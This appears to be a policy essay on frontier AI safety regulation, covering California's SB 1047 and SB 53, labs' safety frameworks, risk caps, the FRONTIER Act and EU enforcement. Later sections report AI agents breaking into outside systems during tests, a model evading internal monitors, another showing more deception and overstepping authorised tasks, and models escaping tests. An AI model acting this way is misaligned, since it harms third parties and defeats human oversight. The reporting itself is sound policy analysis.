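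The company's executives, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company argued that if developers were still learning which precautions work, a new state agency with no experience building models would probably learn more slowly. A mistaken rule, it said, could bind the whole industry to poor practice.

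Anthropic proposed three rules instead. Developers that spend more than $100 million on training would have to publish a protocol, but they would decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against developers that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or that lied about it, and would intervene over safety itself only when a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a protocol below the standard of best practice materially contributed to it, the developer would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model.

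The third rule needed a justification because courts don't normally blame a toolmaker for a customer's crime. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. It said a company with that power has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. It added that the approach should suit honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against dangers they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

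However, if a company that doubted the risk of biological weapons were wrong, strangers would die. Deterrence also depends on how much a company stands to lose. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the bill's penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million, even though the harm would have been at least $500 million. Most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages, which a company can pay only up to the limit of its assets and insurance. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against a general power to stop an obviously reckless release, and its own proposal kept an exception for imminent danger.

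### What changed in August

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests on 15 August and refused others.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Penalties before harm only for failing to publish or follow a protocol, for lying about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties on developers only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Abolished; its main tasks went to the Government Operations Agency, under a board enlarged from five members to nine |
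| Let courts weigh the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for models and computing | Dropped |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| Report incidents within 15 days | Kept at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |
| Let the agency raise the compute threshold | Agency could move it either way |

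The final bill was more lenient on fines than Anthropic had asked. A developer that never published a protocol would have faced a court order to publish one, but no set fine unless someone was hurt or the danger was imminent.

Earlier drafts required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which was close to a promise about the result. The final version instead required "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, and this change affected the whole bill. The auditor's role had also shrunk since June. The committee's draft would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model after 2027 without a certificate from an accredited auditor. The final bill required a yearly audit but no certificate, and developers didn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

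ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's* reported that some critics thought Wiener's changes weakened the bill too much. The members of Congress who had asked Newsom for a veto thought the changes did not go far enough. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

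Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) said the new version of the bill was halfway between the original and what the company had wanted, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors might have to interpret the vague phrase "reasonable care". It expected serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

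Axios counted Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as another cautious supporter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill outright.

### The veto

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to how SB 1047 determined what to regulate. He rejected OpenAI's argument, saying that California might well have to act alone if Congress didn't. He also said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

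Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

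Wiener answered the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that the governor's office had not raised these points in time to fix them. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Without the bill, he said, the companies would face no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

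The complaint about inconsistency is partly fair, because adding small models would have widened the bill while exempting basic functions would have narrowed it. A governor who thinks size is the wrong measure can consistently want both changes, but he then needs a better measure.

Newsom's suggestion to regulate AI by how it is used doesn't fit the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. It works for hiring software or medical devices, where the danger comes from a particular deployment that a law can specify. He had just signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks. But someone who wants help with a nerve agent may use the same chat window as a chemistry student doing homework. If a thief steals the model's weights, the developer's intended use is irrelevant. For these risks, a regulator has to know what the model can do, and the developer has to find out before release.

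Newsom's warning about small models was stronger, as the reasoning models that began to appear in September 2024 soon showed. The state agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed, as the Assembly committee admitted in June. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train until the legislature changed the law. But the veto left large models uncovered as well as small ones.

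Legislators could also have addressed the complaint about basic functions. An early draft exempted models that lacked dangerous abilities, but developers had to establish this before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called that a catch-22. In June the committee removed the exemption instead of moving it to after testing. If the committee had moved it, a developer whose large model had proved harmless would have escaped most of the later paperwork, and Newsom would have had less to object to.

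### What had gone by 2025

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and does not consider how a model is used. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". This suggests he minded a crude threshold less when it triggered lighter duties.

SB 53, the 2025 law that followed SB 1047, kept the requirements for published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the yearly outside audit and the customer checks by cloud providers. It also no longer tied penalties to the cost of training. Developers got 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked in July 2024.

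Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic had proposed three rules, and the new law broadly matched the first two. It requires developers to write and publish their own frameworks, and it lets the state penalise those who break or misrepresent them. It left out the third rule, shared liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that it thought such a rule was needed because, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

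## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides, 2023–2026

SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework but lets them decide how much risk to accept. Several had been publishing frameworks voluntarily since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR itself, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. METR later counted twelve frameworks.

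### How a safety framework works

In each framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards each ability requires before release or, in the most serious cases, before training continues. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The current OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents all include a threshold for models that help people with little expertise to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this level "High" and applies it to models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means OpenAI compares what novices can do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent,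 or could carry out the whole process without a human.

OpenAI's tests cover the process of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. It can then order slower studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways to get better results from it.

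If a model reaches High, OpenAI must add safeguards before release, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its users or restricting access. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, which covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing. Its safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) and rewards for outsiders who find ways past them. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make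 the final decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at the point where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company must then write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk. The governance section doesn't name a committee or an officer, although an earlier text, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), had named several bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, calls the new section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

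None of the three companies states how likely an attack must be for the risk to be unacceptable. OpenAI wants the risk "sufficiently" minimised, Google DeepMind wants it at "an acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends a strong argument that attacks will not become "significantly more likely". A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.

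OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds are far higher than those in American statutes, so an attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI and Anthropic handle the legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for its duties in California and the EU.

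### The promise in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

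The governments let the companies choose those thresholds, with outside advice where appropriate. A company could base a threshold on a model's level of ability, an estimate of risk or something else. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties.

A company that sets its own threshold can move it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its framework and left it to other company policies, while Google DeepMind still has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools are merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be dramatically slower without them. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable purpose, and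 admitted that it had been hard to define. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision like this clarifies the threshold or changes it to suit the company.

Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. In a post it updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) describes new, lower "tracked" levels. The level for weapons covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

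Anthropic's original policy said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind the models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

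According to the policy, the public's risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The company that stopped also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such promises from any lab worthless. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast".

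Anthropic's argument about competitors is sound, but it was just as sound when the company made the promise in 2023. A commitment is most useful to outsiders when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic gave this one up as the likely sacrifice grew.

Anthropic has kept narrower commitments. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match their safety. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. In a close race against even one careless competitor, neither condition would hold, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

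All three frameworks now let the company take competitors' models into account.

| Company | When competitors' conduct counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | After it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
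| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whenever it assesses the misuse risk left after safeguards | No special conditions; other public models are one factor among several |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | When risk across the industry is high and the comparison helps to justify going ahead | It must explain the comparison in a published risk report; if the comparison plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must approve |

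There is a decent case for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a weapon, strict limits on a similar model prevent few attacks and still inconvenience honest researchers. But each company's model becomes part of the baseline against which the next company measures its added risk. Five developers could each add a little risk, correctly describe their own addition as small, and together produce a total that none of them would have accepted alone. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the other developer is also a weak limit if that developer has almost no safeguards.

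### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed model development in the summer of 2026. Its agents had broken into a third party's systems during a cybersecurity test, in what the company calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Then, on 7 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a coming model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The new monitoring alone increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 percent.

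OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its 1 September post, *Path to Astra* (2026). The post formally rated Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model at that level, and declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development after a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI had delayed parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

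OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for its decision. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. In another test, the predecessor tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Outsiders can't tell from these results whether the risk was acceptable, because OpenAI has never stated how much risk it would accept.

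On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. So OpenAI shelved the model because of its behaviour, not because it had reached a new level of dangerous ability. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

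These decisions weaken the claim that a company will fall behind if it holds back while its competitors continue. OpenAI held back more than once in two months and was still among the leaders in November. But the broad pauses in training each lasted about two weeks or less, though OpenAI held back some individual runs for longer, and Anthropic was worried about an indefinite pause. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

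OpenAI no longer defends that arrangement as permanent. On 9 September Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked governments for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. Neither company has proposed a numerical limit on risk.

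### Limits fixed in advance

Public bodies set such limits in aviation and nuclear power. The US standard for aircraft, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that an average person living near a reactor should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year at the time, so the goal was equivalent to a risk of roughly one in two million a year.

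In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophe with almost the same number of casualties but set no probability threshold.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wanted regulators to set a limit on acceptable risk for AI. More recent work looks at how a company could show that it had met it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that a safety case must justify calling a system "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Someone still has to decide what "acceptably" means, and even the EU's code of practice has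 companies write their own criteria for accepting risk.

### The FRONTIER Act's test

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would weigh a model's risks against its benefits instead of capping the risks. A developer would have done enough to reduce risk if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Large developers would still choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the safeguards pass the benefit test, using methods that a Commerce Department official had approved. The official would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fail, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

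This test and a fixed cap can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people.

1/10,000 × 10,000 deaths = 1 expected death a year

Suppose also that the model speeds up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year. It passes the FRONTIER Act's test easily. But if a regulator had capped the yearly chance of such an attack at one in a million, the model would fail however many lives it saved, because its risk is 100 times too high.

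The cap in this example roughly matches British practice. An attack that kills 10,000 people is 200 times as deadly as an accident that kills 50. If it must also be 200 times as rare, the British limit of one in 5,000 becomes one in a million.

Supporters of the benefit test can point out that the cap would result in an average of 199 more deaths a year. This is a serious objection, and regulators in other industries also consider benefits, since a limit of zero risk would ground every aircraft. But they weigh the benefits once, when they set the limit, and an airline can't argue later that a popular route justifies a less safe plane. Under the FRONTIER Act, the benefits would be weighed again for each model, and the developer that wants to release it would supply much of the evidence.

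Averages also treat 10,000 deaths in one week as equal to one death a year for 10,000 years. Most people would consider the first much worse, since it could overwhelm hospitals and leave whole towns without doctors or drinking water.

The bill's definition has other weaknesses. It counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so thousands of small frauds would not count against the model. It also requires nothing more once the benefits exceed the risk. In the example, a cheap safeguard might cut the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but the developer could skip it and still meet the definition. British safety law generally requires employers to keep adding precautions until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Congress could add a similar rule without adopting a cap.

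### Whether anyone can estimate the odds

Developers mainly respond to a cap by arguing that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

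The invented example shows how hard the problem is. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously attempt such an attack. To keep the added chance below one in a million, the model could raise each person's chance of success by at most:

1/1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/100,000,000

No experiment could detect such a small difference. A trial with a few hundred volunteers can show whether a model helps people complete a laboratory procedure, but experts then have to guess how much that would help a real attacker and how many attackers there are. If there are 1,000 instead of 100, the risk allowed for each one is ten times smaller. Aircraft engineers are in a much better position because they can test parts until they break and use records from millions of flights.

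This is a strong argument against making every release depend on a calculated probability, but it isn't a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's test to a cap. The bill requires developers to estimate the same probability and also forecast the benefits. To meet a cap, a developer only has to show that the risk is below it, which may be possible without a precise figure. For instance, if a model can't help with the early steps of making a weapon, the developer doesn't need to know exactly how many people would try to make one.

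The nuclear commission uses numerical safety goals to guide the rules it writes for reactors, rather than to decide each licence. A government could do the same for AI by publishing a tolerable level of risk and using capability tests to judge individual releases. Critics could then argue about whether a company's threshold was strict enough to meet the public goal, whereas now they can argue only about words such as "sufficiently".

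### Whose benefits count, and who bears the risk

The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't specify whose benefits count. A developer could presumably cite its customers' savings along with new medicines, and the savings would be easier to document. An engineered disease would endanger many people who never use the model and live in countries that had no part in the decision. Under a test of total benefits, large gains for some people can justify a small risk of death for others who gain very little. The American nuclear goal doesn't allow that trade, because it protects people who live near a reactor regardless of how much electricity everyone else gets.

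A cap can also harm people who have no say in it. If it delays a medicine, patients may die who would otherwise have lived. Their deaths matter as much as those of an attack's victims, but they are harder to identify. This is a good reason to consider the benefits when setting the cap, but a weaker reason to let a developer weigh them against the risks, since the developer collects the revenue from a release and bears only a small part of the risk. Anthropic already makes such a judgment about its own models, and promises to explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits to the world justify the risks.

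A cap would also have to cover the industry as a whole. Epoch AI expected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by early 2027. If each posed the maximum allowed risk of one in a million, the combined chance of an attack would be about one in 33,000 a year. To keep the total at one in a million, someone would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies, and none of them has the authority to do that.

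## The European code of practice, 2025–2026

The European Union, like California, has companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But a European regulator sees those criteria in full, and since August 2026 it has had the power to act when it finds them too weak.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, and published the code on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security concerns systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers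 to test and secure their models.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

### From the first risk assessment to release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) builds on the safety frameworks that most large developers already had. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models.

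Before release, the company works through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and outside information such as past incidents and forecasts.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that signatories of the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the code came out, but it signed the code and so has to assess manipulation for Europe.

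In the third step, signatories commit to "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*). They then decide on that basis "whether or not to proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model. The company defines what is acceptable. It must normally set measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, justify them, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The code does not say what probability of a disaster is acceptable, and the companies' own frameworks also leave this open.

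A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The company's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process input from external actors, including governments" affects the decision to go ahead. A company could comply by writing that governments have no influence on that decision.

The company also sends the AI Office a report on each model. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks. It is due by release, but a company that first sends an interim version can take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The company must keep monitoring the model after release. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity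 breach, and ten for a death.

The code is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework about who inside a company is responsible for risk. Signatories must describe how they divide four tasks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission study published in October 2026, lists these as risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It adds a detailed checklist because this part of the code needed the most clarification.

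### When a company needs outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models unless a model is "already proven comparably safe" or evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts", as Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the exceptions. The code's example of a reasonable effort is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

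The first exception is sensible for a minor update to a model that has already gone through the full process. It is less useful to a company releasing its most capable model yet, because there may be no comparable model to cite. The second exception is riskier, because few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, and those that can may be busy. A company could then release a new and more dangerous model with no outside evaluation, though it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

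Evaluators must get adequate access to the model. The institute's summary mentions access to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Without those versions, an outside evaluator may learn little more than how often the model refuses requests.

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, went further on outside testing. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, it would have had signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office, although the Act does not require such outside audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk,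 agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98 percent thought such audits technically feasible.

Industry lobbyists objected in early 2025 that the access and resources promised to evaluators went far beyond existing practice. They wanted the code to accept more methods, such as outside contributions to a company's own tests and rewards for people who find flaws. The final code still requires independent evaluators and gives them deep access, but it includes the two exceptions and lets the company choose the evaluators. The AI Office does its own testing only when it uses its separate powers under the Act.

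Companies got more of what they wanted on paperwork. Lobbyists had called six-monthly reviews of the frameworks redundant, and under the final code reviews are due every 12 months unless something goes wrong sooner. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped a set of performance indicators but still had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter.

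The sharpest complaints from the other side were about the list of risks. The first draft had named six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the present four were compulsory, and developers could choose whether to consider discrimination. Civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, because the law counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk. Some critics distrusted the whole process. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) described a concern that it was a "Trojan Horse" through which people with ties to the companies could get around the EU's normal lawmaking.

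As a compromise, the final code kept the compulsory list at four risks but also requires signatories to search for other systemic risks, and that search must consider risks to fundamental rights. The signatory decides whether any such risk is serious enough to count as systemic, so a developer that believes its model discriminates only slightly can stop after the search.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

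The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published in August includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

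Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second claim has some support on outside evaluation. The code makes outside evaluators the rule, while a recital in the Act mentions internal or independent external testing, which suggests that internal tests may sometimes be enough. The code is voluntary, but refusing to sign it did not release Meta from any duty in the Act.

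A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such developers compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and it warns that they may face more requests for information. So the code works as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Meta could argue, for instance, that its internal tests are as reliable as an outside evaluator's, but it would have to produce the evidence.

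Signing has practical advantages, since the Commission can focus on whether a company is following the code and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. However, under the code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, giving some companies the extra time they had hoped for. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU rules already cover, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule, on 2 August 2026.

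The high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, while the systemic-risk duties depend on how capable and influential a general-purpose model is, whatever its users do with it. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the firm's high-risk duties for the tool don't start until December 2027, but OpenAI's duties for the underlying model already apply.

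### The AI Office's powers and its staff

Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models before release. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is:

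0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

A regulation in force since 10 August details the procedure, including how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation's text.

It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Both counts are well short of the 100 that the code's chairs had wanted. The chairs' July 2025 statement, in Future of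 Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They urged the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done.

### Questions, but no fines

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request gets another one, and can be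 fined if it ignores that too.

By then, several developers' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Google reported a similar case in September.

These incidents exposed a weakness in the reporting duty. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, treats this as a failure to file a required report. The law may be less clear, since it covers only "serious" incidents and, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted, leaves some doubt about how severe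 an incident has to be. While that doubt remains, the company that caused an incident is also the first to judge whether to report it.

The Commission put more pressure on AI companies in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and self-improving AI systems. The same day, Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The code already expects this of signatories, but it lets each company decide what counts as success.

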